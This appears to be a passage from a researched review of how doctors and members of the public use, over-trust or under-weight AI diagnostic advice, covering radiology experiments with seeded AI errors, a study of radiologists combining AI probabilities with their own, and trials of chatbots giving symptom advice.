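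When the AI was right, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points, from 49.2% to 62.6%. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 4.8 points, from 62.3% to 57.5%. Only the gain was statistically significant. Students gained about as much as qualified staff from correct feedback (13.0 points versus 14.7) but lost more from incorrect feedback (9.6 versus 4.3).

Participants' unaided accuracy affects this comparison, because without the AI they made more errors on the examinations it got right than on those it got wrong. In net terms, right feedback removed about a quarter of their errors, and wrong feedback turned about one in 13 of their correct readings into errors, or one in six for students. The AI's mistakes therefore fell on cases where people were relatively well placed to catch them. Researchers who plant errors may put them in cases where people are less able to do so.

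The conditions were far from clinical, since 43% of the participants used a phone and unaided accuracy was barely above chance. Their trust in the AI fell by 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 5 during the experiment, which suggests that some noticed how weak the AI was.

A biased AI can also lower diagnostic accuracy more than a standard AI raises it. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) summarises an experiment with written cases of hospital patients. Clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw a standard AI's predictions with explanations, and fell by 11.3 points when they saw a deliberately biased AI's predictions. Explanations did not reduce the harm. The Hospitalist gives the clinicians' unaided accuracy as 73%, which left them less room to improve and more room to get worse than Rainey's participants had.

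### A right category and a wrong plan

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, separately scored how doctors classified a finding and what they decided to do about it. They used ChatGPT to write 15 fictional breast-imaging reports, which two radiologists checked and edited. Each report came in two versions, one with a reasonable AI estimate of cancer risk and one with an estimate that was off by 33 to 80 percentage points. Twenty radiology residents saw one version of each report, assigned a BI-RADS category and chose a plan such as biopsy or routine screening.

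When doctors were shown wrong estimates, the share of correct plans fell from 84.0% to 67.3%. The share of correct categories fell from 72.7% to 62.0%, but this drop was not quite statistically significant. Nearly all of the harm was among early-stage residents, whose share of correct plans fell from 77.3% to 45.3%. The share for advanced residents barely changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%.

Residents categorised 93 cases correctly despite a wrong estimate, but in about 18 of these (19.4%) their plan still followed the estimate. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues describe these residents as having altered their plans, but nobody recorded the plans before the residents saw the estimate. The residents might have chosen the same plan in some of these cases anyway, and a comparison group that saw no estimate would have shown how many.

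The paper reports a wrong category with a right plan in only 4.3% of evaluations, and concludes that residents stay independent when classifying but not when deciding. Its own totals rule out that figure. Of the 150 evaluations with a wrong estimate, 93 had the right category and 101 had the right plan. If 18 of the 93 had a wrong plan, 75 had both right. The other 26 right plans, 17% of the 150 evaluations, must have accompanied a wrong category. Residents therefore sometimes chose the right category and the wrong plan, but they more often did the reverse, which the paper treats as rare.

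A doctor can choose the right plan without reading the lesion correctly, as early-stage residents often did. For malignant cases with an accurate AI estimate, they chose the right plan 92% of the time but the right category only 44% of the time. When the estimate was wrong, they chose the right plan only 48% of the time. Many may have based the plan on the AI's estimate without being able to classify the lesion, which works only when the estimate is right.

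What went wrong is less clear when a resident chose the right category and then followed the wrong estimate. BI-RADS categories normally imply a plan, so classifying a lesion as suspicious and then recommending routine screening looks inconsistent. But the resident may have based the category on the reported findings and the plan on everything they knew, including the AI's estimate. In that case they did not misread anything, and the question is whether they gave the estimate too much weight. More practice at classifying lesions would not help in either case.

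### Was following the AI a mistake?

Whether following the AI was an interpretive error depends on the evidence the doctors had, including the AI's record. The radiologists in the Dratsch experiment had good reason to expect a more accurate AI than they got, since they had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. If a reader started with no idea how accurate the AI was and recognised all ten as correct, a standard estimate of its accuracy would be 11 out of 12, or 92%. This estimate uses Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. The AI's actual accuracy on the next 40 mammograms was 70%. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that the 30% error rate is far above that of systems in clinical use, and that the readers believed the suggestions came from a real AI product.

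Even at 70% accuracy, the AI was hard for most of the radiologists to beat. If the accuracy figures in the table apply to those 40 mammograms, the inexperienced readers got about 62% right, the moderately experienced 64% and the very experienced 71%. An inexperienced reader who copied every suggestion would have scored above their group's average. Deferring to the AI looks like a sensible policy for a radiologist with five months of practice and little confidence in their own assessments, even though it led them to the wrong answer on most of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions.

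Accepting a wrong suggestion is arguably an error because the mammogram is evidence about this patient, while the AI's record only shows how often it is right in general. The very experienced readers saw the same ten right suggestions and still rated 45.5% of the same 12 mammograms correctly, so the images held enough evidence for a skilled reader to reject many of the wrong suggestions. Beginners may have lacked the skill to use that evidence, and some of their errors might have occurred without any AI.

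The missed cancers in Bernstein's study are harder to excuse. The radiologists had found nearly all of these cancers unaided, so lack of skill does not explain the misses. The researchers had not planned a run of correct results to win their trust. They told the radiologists, correctly, that the AI scored above 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The labels were wrong on 13% of the images, and four of the 41 "normal" labels belonged to patients with lung cancer. The radiologists did not know how many "normal" labels were wrong in this way, but they knew that the AI was imperfect, and the researchers had told them that the patients were older smokers. The radiologists were deciding only whether to order another scan, so a "normal" label was a poor reason to dismiss a lesion they could see.

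The readers may not have seen what the AI missed. The Taib eye-tracking results suggest that readers search less carefully where a reliable tool has found nothing. This can be a reasonable use of limited attention, but it is a bad habit in a reader whose job includes catching what the AI misses. Whether it counts as an error depends on how much checking the job requires, which none of these experiments specified.

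People who change their answer after seeing an AI's output may also have looked at the case again. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues summarise an experiment in which ten residents read mammograms alone and then with AI, and changed the category in 9.7% of readings. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports that the residents' stated reasons were fairly evenly divided between a finding they had overlooked, greater trust in the AI than in themselves, and other or unclear reasons. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason.

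It is also unclear whether the problem is specific to machines. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the second of two readers was more likely to overturn a wrong first opinion when it came from an AI than when it came from a person. If doctors find it difficult to judge advice of any kind, warnings about computers may fail to address the problem.

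Warnings may not be enough. Sánchez also reports a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received advice with serious errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the course helped.

A better test would keep the images and the wrong suggestions the same but vary the AI's track record. One group of radiologists might first see the AI get ten out of ten cases right, and another might see it get six out of ten, with the correct answers shown to both. If the second group then followed far fewer of the wrong suggestions, that would suggest radiologists take the track record into account, and some of the first group's errors would look like the result of justified trust. If both groups followed the wrong suggestions equally often, the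 AI's track record could not excuse their errors.

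## Radiologists combining AI probabilities with their own judgement

Most doctors in the seeded-error experiments saw a category or label that they could accept or reject. Many AI tools give a probability instead. A radiologist who puts the chance of disease at 25% and then sees the AI give 60% has to decide how much to change their estimate. Probabilities also make tool errors harder to define. An AI that gives a healthy patient a 40% chance of disease has not reported anything false, so researchers have to judge its probabilities over many patients.

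Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied how 227 professional radiologists combined AI probabilities with their own judgement. They estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to the AI's evidence and to their own, compared the results with an ideal user's conclusions, and attributed the shortfall to two mistakes.

### The experiment

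The radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. Most worked for companies that read scans remotely for US healthcare providers, and 33 were staff of a Vietnamese hospital group. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 program trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It uses only the X-ray and gives a probability for each of several findings.

The radiologists always saw the X-ray. Depending on the condition, they also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. The clinical history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. For each finding, the radiologists used a slider to give the probability that it was present and, unless they had ruled it out, said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results concern two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central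 chest.

| Design | Radiologists | Patients each | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repeats | 159 | 60 | Different patients in each condition |
| Repeats after a break | 33 | 60 | Every patient in all four conditions, at least two weeks apart |
| AI on the second reading | 35 | 50 | Every patient first without AI, then with it |

The estimated weights come from 68 radiologists, because only the designs with repeat readings show how the same radiologist judged the same patient with and without AI. A radiologist might remember an AI probability from an earlier session, but the researchers found no sign that earlier probabilities influenced later readings. Showing the AI probability only at the second reading avoids that risk but mixes the effect of the AI with the effect of looking twice.

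For the reference standard, five specialist chest radiologists at Mount Sinai in New York read every X-ray with access to the clinical history. A finding counted as present if their average probability for it was above 50%. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, and where one exists, doctors order it only for some patients.

### An accurate AI that did not help

The AI had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.85, meaning that it would give a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher probability than a randomly chosen patient without it 85% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. The AI outscored 78% of the radiologists. A simple formula that combined a radiologist's unaided probability with the AI's scored 0.88, which suggests that each probability contained information the other lacked.

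When the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, the average gap between their own probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%, but their answers did not get closer to the reference standard. Without AI or clinical history, their probabilities differed from the reference standard (1 if a finding was present, 0 if absent) by 0.226 on average. Adding the AI changed this by 0.003, well within the margin of error. Clinical history reduced the error by 4%, so the radiologists could make use of extra information.

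The average includes both cases where the AI helped and cases where it hurt. Radiologists did better with the AI when it put the chance of disease below 20%, and worse when it gave an uncertain probability, roughly between 20% and 60%. An ideal user can ignore a probability that adds no information, so seeing it should never make their answers worse on average. Harm across a whole range of AI probabilities therefore suggests a problem with how the radiologists used them.

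The AI also appeared to help when radiologists had been uncertain without it, and to do harm when they had been confident that disease was absent. This evidence is weaker because part of the pattern could arise by chance. Someone who gives an extreme answer on one reading tends to give a less extreme one on another, with or without AI. Sorting cases by the AI's probability avoids this problem because that probability is the same on every reading.

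The researchers offered some radiologists a chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy, which made no significant difference, so lack of effort is not an obvious explanation. Few radiologists dismissed the AI. In a survey at the end, 16% thought it inaccurate and 13% thought it unlikely to help in clinical practice.

### Weighing two pieces of evidence

The reliance and discrimination losses described earlier measure how often and in which cases people follow an AI. With probabilities, researchers can also measure how far people move. Agarwal and colleagues used an equation from the economist David Grether:

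log(final odds) = b × log(AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

Own odds are the radiologist's odds of disease before seeing the AI's output, so a probability of 25% is odds of 1 to 3. The AI's evidence is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the AI gives the reported probability to patients with the disease than to patients without it. An ideal user multiplies the two quantities, so the weights b and d are both 1. Agarwal and colleagues use "automation neglect" for cases where b is smaller than d, meaning that the radiologist gives the AI's evidence too little weight relative to their own. They use "automation bias" for cases where b is larger than d, which is narrower than the term's usual clinical meaning.

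Suppose a radiologist's own odds are 1 to 3 and the AI's evidence is 9 to 1. If the two are independent, the correct odds are 9 to 3, a probability of 75%. The selected estimates of the weights were 0.26 for the AI's evidence (b) and 0.88 for the radiologist's own odds (d). Applied as exponents, these weights shrink the AI's evidence from 9 to about 1.8 and move the radiologist's own odds from 0.33 to about 0.38. Multiplying the two results gives odds of 0.67, a probability of about 40%.

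The correct probability may be higher than both the radiologist's own estimate and the AI's. The specialists judged the two broad findings present in about 15% of readings. At that base rate, a well-calibrated AI with evidence of 9 to 1 in favour of a finding would display about 61%. If the radiologist's own estimate is 25%, both figures are above the base rate, so two independent readings support each other and together justify 75%. Averaging the two figures would give 43%, close to what the estimated weights predict.

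### Counting the same X-ray twice

The AI and the radiologist assess the same X-ray, so their evidence is not independent. If a faint shadow raises both probabilities, the AI's probability partly reflects evidence the radiologist has already counted. In the example, if the AI adds no new evidence, the correct answer stays at 25%. If it adds evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1, the correct answer is 40%, which matches the result from the estimated weights. Judging whether this radiologist moved too little or too far requires knowing how much the evidence overlaps.

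Agarwal and colleagues compared three versions of the equation. One treats the AI's evidence as independent of the radiologist's, another allows for overlap on the finding in question, and the last allows for overlap across all findings. The version that ignores overlap fitted the radiologists' answers best by a wide margin. When the AI's figure was between 20% and 60%, radiologists gave higher probabilities with the AI than without it, whereas an ideal user would have lowered them. Only the version that ignores overlap reproduced this increase. The researchers call this second mistake, ignoring the overlap, signal dependence neglect.

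Under-weighting the AI loses some of its help but cannot, by itself, make a radiologist do worse than they would have done without it. Suppose a radiologist allows for any overlap and gives full weight to their own evidence (d = 1) but too little to the AI's (b = 0.26). In the independent case, they move from 25% to 37% when they should have moved to 75%. They move in the right direction but not far enough, so if the AI changes their decision, it would have changed the ideal user's decision in the same way.

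A radiologist who ignores the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own can adjust their estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a radiologist sees a worrying shadow in each of 100 hypothetical patients and gives each a 30% chance of disease, and 30 of them have it. The AI gives about 40% to six of those 30 and to 28 of the 70 healthy patients. It gives most of the other patients with the disease a higher figure, because it also detects the shadow. Only six of the 34 patients given about 40% have the disease, or 18%, so the AI's figure should lower the radiologist's estimate even though it is above 30%.

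Among all patients, though, a figure of 40% might be four times as common in those with the disease as in those without it, because the AI gives most healthy patients a figure near zero. A radiologist who treats this 4 to 1 ratio as independent evidence will raise their estimate. Even if they give the AI's evidence a weight of only 0.26 and their own evidence full weight, they will go from 30% to 38%. In the experiment, the median radiologist's recommendations implied that missing a disease was about twice as bad as a false alarm, which justifies follow-up above 33%. A radiologist with that threshold would therefore order a needless follow-up because of the AI.

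To check this explanation, Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by how ignoring the overlap would distort the AI's evidence.

| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Change in average error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Understates the AI's evidence | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Overstates it | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Reverses its direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

The AI helped in the first group and hurt in the other two, as one would expect if radiologists ignored the overlap. Weighted by the groups' shares, the three changes add up to about 0.002, so the average barely changed. The selected equation predicts the right direction in each group but underestimates the changes, especially the improvement in the first.

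### How firm is the attribution?

These findings depend on the reference standard, which is expert opinion. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the analysis with several other standards, including the consensus of the participating radiologists other than the one being assessed.

| Reference standard | Radiologists the AI outscored | Change in average error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Five specialists | 78% | +0.003 |
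| Five specialists, clear cases only | 61% | +0.007 |
| Five specialists, disease present above 30% | 78% | −0.001 |
| Participants who saw the clinical history | 43% | +0.008 |
| Participants who saw only the X-ray | 48% | +0.019 |

The changes in error are for readings without clinical history, and each has a standard error of about 0.004. Judged against the participants' own consensus, the AI was slightly worse than the typical radiologist, so giving it too little weight looks less like a mistake. But that consensus favours the participants, because it counts any error most of them share as correct. The five specialists all came from one hospital and may also share habits. The AI did not clearly help under any of these standards, though the error fell by 0.006 when the researchers scored answers against the specialists' average probability instead of a yes-or-no answer.

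The result also depends on the type of score. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, converted the radiologists' probabilities into yes-or-no answers on all 15 findings for which the AI gave a prediction. Average accuracy was then slightly higher with AI (90.61%) than without it (90.09%).

The ideal user is also an estimate. Agarwal and colleagues trained a machine-learning model to predict the reference standard from the AI's figures, the radiologist's unaided probabilities and the radiologist's identity. They generated its predictions for patients left out of the training but chose its settings using the same patients, which they acknowledge could make it look slightly too good. They also assume that a radiologist's stated probabilities capture everything the radiologist saw that overlaps with the AI's evidence, but a probability entered on a slider can't show, for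 example, that the radiologist noticed a shadow and dismissed it as a rib.

Automation neglect is the less secure of the two findings, because some radiologists' stated probabilities may have been systematically too high or too low. When the researchers replaced the unaided probabilities with the rates of disease they corresponded to, the estimated weights became 0.60 for the AI's evidence and 0.64 for the radiologist's own, so the imbalance almost disappeared. In the odds example, these weights give 65% instead of 40%. The evidence for the second mistake, ignoring overlap, held up better. The version that ignores overlap still fitted best, although every version now fitted much worse. The paper describes its results as robust to this change, but that is true only of which version fits best, not of the size of the imbalance.

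The two mistakes may also be harder to separate than they look. A radiologist who knew that the AI's evidence overlapped with their own, but did not know how much in each case, might sensibly give the AI less weight in every case. In the equation, this would appear as a low weight on the AI and a failure to allow for overlap. Even so, a better discount was probably available, because the formula that reached an AUC of 0.88 also used fixed weights.

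Grether's equation may be the wrong model of how people revise their estimates. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) had 377 US residents estimate the probability that a person in a photograph was over 21, then see an AI's recommendation of "over" or "under" and revise their answer. People moved furthest when the AI contradicted a confident first answer, where the equation predicts small changes in probability. Rules in which people move part of the way towards an answer consistent with the AI's captured over 90% of the predictable variation, against 42% for the equation. Kovach and colleagues found suggestive signs of the same pattern in the radiologists' data. However, they note that the 2023 working-paper version of the radiology study found that the equation fitted better than 11 other models.

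### Faulty reasoning or a wrong picture of the AI

Agarwal and colleagues do not say whether the radiologists reasoned badly, or reasoned well but from a mistaken idea of how the AI behaves. Their data could hardly settle the question. Kovach and colleagues show that if a person may believe anything about how the AI's answers relate to their own evidence, correct reasoning can lead them to revise their probability in almost any way, unless they started at 0% or 100%.

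If the cause was a misunderstanding of the AI, better information about it might help. Kovach and colleagues told about half of their participants how accurate the AI was and how often it gave each recommendation to people over and under 21. This made little difference to how participants revised their answers. But participants' beliefs about the AI's average accuracy were already roughly right, and the researchers did not tell them how its errors related to their own.

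The radiologists had a similar gap in their knowledge. They knew that the AI used only the X-ray, because they had to answer a question about this correctly before starting, so they had no good reason to treat its evidence as wholly independent of their own. Doing so was an interpretive error. But to work out how much to discount the AI's evidence, they needed to know how often it was right when they were unsure. The training gave them performance statistics and 50 example X-rays with the AI's predictions, but the instructions don't mention correct diagnoses for the examples. Part of the shortfall may therefore be due to missing information.

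Radiologists may also benefit more from AI when they know how reliable their own judgement is. Among radiologists with similar unaided accuracy, Martin found that those whose average confidence better matched their accuracy gained more from the AI, by about half a percentage point for each standard deviation. This is an association, so it does not show that teaching radiologists to judge their own accuracy would produce the same gain. Yu, Moehring and colleagues had earlier analysed 140 of the radiologists in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (2024) and found that unaided performance did not consistently predict who would benefit.

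A better test would show one group of radiologists the correct diagnosis after each practice case, alongside their own probability and the AI's, and give another group the same practice without the diagnoses. If the first group then stopped raising their estimates when the AI's probability should have lowered them, that would suggest the original error came from a lack of knowledge. If they kept making the error, faulty reasoning would be more likely, as long as the practice included enough cases to learn from.

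*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examines radiologists using an AI that flags pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. As they gained experience, their disagreements with the AI fell sharply and then levelled off. This could mean that they had learned when to trust it or that they had begun to defer to it too readily.

### Dividing the cases between AI and doctor

If radiologists can't be taught to combine AI probabilities with their own judgement well, a hospital could stop asking them to. Agarwal and colleagues used the AI's probability of disease to calculate whether each case should go to the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with AI. When the probability was very low, seeing it improved radiologists' answers, but the AI alone did better still. When it was intermediate, radiologists did better without seeing it. Seeing the AI's probabilities also did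 not save them time.

The best way to divide cases between radiologists and the AI depends on the cost of missing a disease. For cloudy areas in the lungs, when a radiologist's reading costs $10, the AI alone should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss is costly enough, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, mostly without the AI. If radiologists combined the AI's probabilities with their own judgement ideally, the AI would decide only 21% of cases alone at $10,000 per miss, and radiologists would use its probabilities in all the others.

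This calculation considers one finding at a time, but an X-ray can show several. It also uses readings by radiologists who saw a mixture of easy and hard cases. If a hospital sent them only the cases on which the AI was uncertain, they might realise that every case was difficult and read them differently. Another option is to ask radiologists for a probability before they see the AI's and let software combine the two. Agarwal and colleagues leave this for future work because radiologists might change their answers to influence the result.

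*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that decides together whether to consult a person, what to show them and how to combine their answer with the AI's. The method learns from past cases how people respond to different presentations of an AI's output. It can adjust to a new cost of consulting a person without retraining. In tests that included recorded readings by radiologists using AI, it did as well as or better than the methods it was compared with.

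Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author of the radiologist experiment, and the physician-scientist Eric Topol argued more broadly for separating the roles of AI and radiologists in a 2025 editorial. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) describes their three models. In the AI-first model, the AI does the initial work, such as preparing the clinical context from a patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan. In the doctor-first model, the radiologist reads the scan and the AI helps with later tasks, such as writing the report. In the case allocation model, the AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest.

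Of the three models, only case allocation closely resembles the division that Agarwal and colleagues calculated, so their experiment offers little direct evidence for the other two. Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programmes in real clinics to measure accuracy, efficiency, radiologists' satisfaction and later outcomes.

Separating the roles also changes which errors can occur. If the AI clears an X-ray alone, no radiologist interprets its output, so a missed disease is a tool error. If the AI prepares the clinical history and omits a relevant symptom, that is also a tool error, and the radiologist may be unable to notice it. According to AuntMinnie's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework*, Rajpurkar and Topol think AI systems need to handle context substantially better before hospitals use the AI-first model widely. In the doctor-first model, the AI cannot influence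 the initial reading, but someone still has to check that its report matches the radiologist's findings.

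## Members of the public asking chatbots about symptoms

In the last experiment, the AI read each X-ray directly, so the radiologists had no part in producing its probabilities. Someone who asks a chatbot about a headache writes the tool's input as well as reading its output. If they leave out an important detail, the chatbot may give advice that is wrong for their case, so an overseer can cause a tool error as well as an interpretive one.

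In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well people manage both jobs. Between August and October 2024, they gave each of 1,298 UK adults up to two of ten written scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly develops a severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three groups each consulted a different chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses.

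Three doctors agreed on the best course of action for each scenario. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, listed the conditions they thought plausible, and the researchers combined their lists. A response counted as right if it named at least one condition on the combined list.

### One answer measured at three points

The researchers also gave the models the full scenarios and asked them the same questions. They then searched the participants' conversations for relevant conditions and scored the final answers.

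| Share naming a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of them on average, but they mentioned one in about 69% of conversations with users. The users' final answers included one about half as often as that. The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition.

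An expert quoted in heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* calls the comparison with the models alone somewhat misleading, because people experienced with language models had probably written the queries. In fact, the models received the scenario text and the participants' own questions. But doctors had helped write the scenario text, so it contained facts that a patient might not think to mention.

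### What users left out and chatbots did not ask

To find out why the chatbots did worse in conversation, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of chatbot and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition. One user with the gallstones scenario did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. In seven of the 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. In the other nine, or 30% of all the transcripts, the user added nothing. This share is close to the 26-point drop between scenario and conversation, but with only 30 transcripts the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 48%, so the match is weak evidence.

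The chatbots also made mistakes. In two conversations, they focused on a minor phrase in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia". In two others, they started with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones when the user gave more details. These added suggestions cannot have contributed to the 26-point drop, because the chatbot had already mentioned a right answer, but they may have made it harder for the user to choose.

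Blame is hardest to assign when both the user and the chatbot could have prevented the error. Two users given the scenario of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain, told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as an extreme case of inconsistency, and in The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), Bean comments that "very, very small words make very big differences". But only the user who got the right advice said that the headache had come on suddenly, which is a warning sign of this kind of bleed.

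The user told to lie down had left out a fact from the scenario. But the symptoms they did report can indicate meningitis, which GPT-4o named as a possibility in its reply to the other user, so the advice was poor even given the incomplete description. GPT-4o could have asked how the headache began. The advice was a tool error by the reference standard, but a fuller description or a better chatbot might have prevented it.

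Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, which is why doctors interview them. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the interview matched the final one. If a chatbot's job includes that interview, failing to ask about relevant symptoms is a tool error.

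Hua and colleagues tested whether newer chatbots ask patients questions before giving advice. In July 2026, they sent scripted patient messages for four cases to three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, first with no instructions and then with an instruction to ask the most important questions first. The patient's messages were the same both times, so they could not explain any difference in the replies. In nine of the 12 runs without the instruction, the chatbot's first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions, compared with none of the runs with it.

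The instruction was less effective at getting the models to ask for the decisive fact. One scripted patient reported vomiting, blamed food poisoning and later turned out to be a diabetic who had skipped an insulin injection. Without the instruction, none of the three models asked about chronic illness or regular medicines in its first reply. With it, only one did. Each case ran once per model and condition. No real patients took part, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have answered the questions well.

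Readers of transcripts can also disagree about what happened. One participant in the Oxford experiment appears to have deliberately withheld information to check the chatbot's suggestions against it later. A reader who only counted missing symptoms would record that as a poor description. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026) reports two experts' ratings of the communication in 12 of the Oxford conversations. When a chatbot failed to respond, one rater interpreted it as a technical fault and the other as hostility.

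### Right conditions mixed with wrong ones

In at least about half of the conversations where a chatbot mentioned a relevant condition, the user's final answer did not include one. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Users listed an average of 1.33 in their final answers, of which 38.7% were right. If users had been good at recognising the right conditions, their percentage would have been much higher. Users may also have thought of some of the conditions themselves.

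That does not make every omission an interpretive error. A chatbot that lists three possible causes has not necessarily said anything false, and choosing among them may require the medical knowledge that the user went to the chatbot for. If the conversation gave no reason to prefer the right condition, even an ideal user with a layperson's knowledge could have chosen wrongly. However, some users relied on poor evidence, including one who explained their choice by saying that the AI had seemed confident.

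Users lost no points for naming wrong conditions, so one who copied down everything the chatbot mentioned would have been right about 69% of the time. The question asked for all the conditions relevant to the decision, but some users may have named only the one that decided it. The 69% may also overstate how well the chatbots did, because the researchers had GPT-4o extract the conditions listed in each conversation, which could include one that a chatbot raised only to call it unlikely.

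Participants were randomly assigned to use a chatbot or to join a control group that used its usual sources, so the control group's better results are good evidence that being given a chatbot made people worse at naming conditions. This comparison does not show how much of the harm came from participants' descriptions, the chatbots' answers or participants' reading of those answers. Users did not seem to notice the harm, since those with GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical use.

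Researchers could separate the causes of these losses further by changing the answers and the readers one at a time. They could show participants a model's answer to the full scenario, which would remove any effect of incomplete descriptions. They could also give the existing conversations to new readers, including some doctors, to find out whether laypeople, only experts, or nobody could recognise the right condition.

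### Deciding where to go for help

Better models would be a larger part of the remedy for wrong choices between self-care, a doctor and an ambulance than for failures to name conditions. The models recommended the right course of action only 56.3% of the time, even when given the whole scenario. About 43% of participants' choices were right, with no significant difference between any chatbot group and the control group. Perfect communication would therefore have improved accuracy by only about 13 percentage points, assuming participants always followed the models' advice.

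### Exam questions and simulated patients

Developers often test medical chatbots without human users because it is cheaper. Bean and colleagues checked whether two such tests would have predicted their results with human users. The first test used 236 medical licensing exam questions from MedQA that mentioned conditions relevant to the scenarios. The models usually passed, but their scores had little relation to how people did with the same model on the same scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. Some exam scores were imprecise, since the tinnitus scenario had only six matching questions, but that cannot account for gaps of 60 points.

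The other test replaced the participants with GPT-4o. The researchers told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge and had it consult each of the three chatbots ten times about each scenario.

| | Simulated patients | Human participants with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 60.7% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 57.3% | under 44.2% |

The simulated patients were too successful and too alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. Their scores were also a poor guide to which scenarios people would find hard. When the simulated score for the right course of action was 10 points higher, the human score was only about 2 to 3 points higher on average. For naming conditions, there was no clear relationship between simulated and human scores.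 These estimates are rough because each chatbot had only ten scenarios.

The simulation is more informative as a substitution test because it kept the same chatbots and replaced the person with GPT-4o. This raised the share of answers with a relevant condition by at least 26 points, so a different user could have got much more out of the same tools. But GPT-4o both described the symptoms and read the replies, and it may also have used medical knowledge it was supposed to ignore. The result therefore doesn't show whether people most need help describing symptoms, help choosing among suggestions, or more medical knowledge.

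Evaluators can reasonably use a simulated patient to check how a chatbot behaves, such as whether it asks about medicines before giving advice. To estimate how often people will be misled, they need evidence that the simulated patient omits the same facts and makes the same choices as real people. Otherwise, a high score with a simulated patient could hide the human errors the evaluation is meant to find.

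### Doctors who had GPT-4 and did little better

Even doctors, who know which symptoms matter, can fail to benefit from a capable model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) report a trial from late 2023 in which 50 US doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. For each case, the doctors gave three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an estimated difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

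Goh and colleagues suggest that prompting may explain the gap, since they had carefully refined the prompt they used when testing GPT-4 alone. If so, the problem was the doctors' input to the tool, as it was for the patients who left out symptoms. Sánchez notes that the trial did not test this or other explanations, such as doctors dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. The scoring may also have favoured GPT-4. Answers earned points for listing evidence correctly, and a language model can fill in a form more fully than a doctor with ten minutes per case.

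Later trials had better results. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* reports on 92 doctors who made treatment and testing decisions between November 2023 and April 2024. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, the doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher and took about two minutes longer per case.

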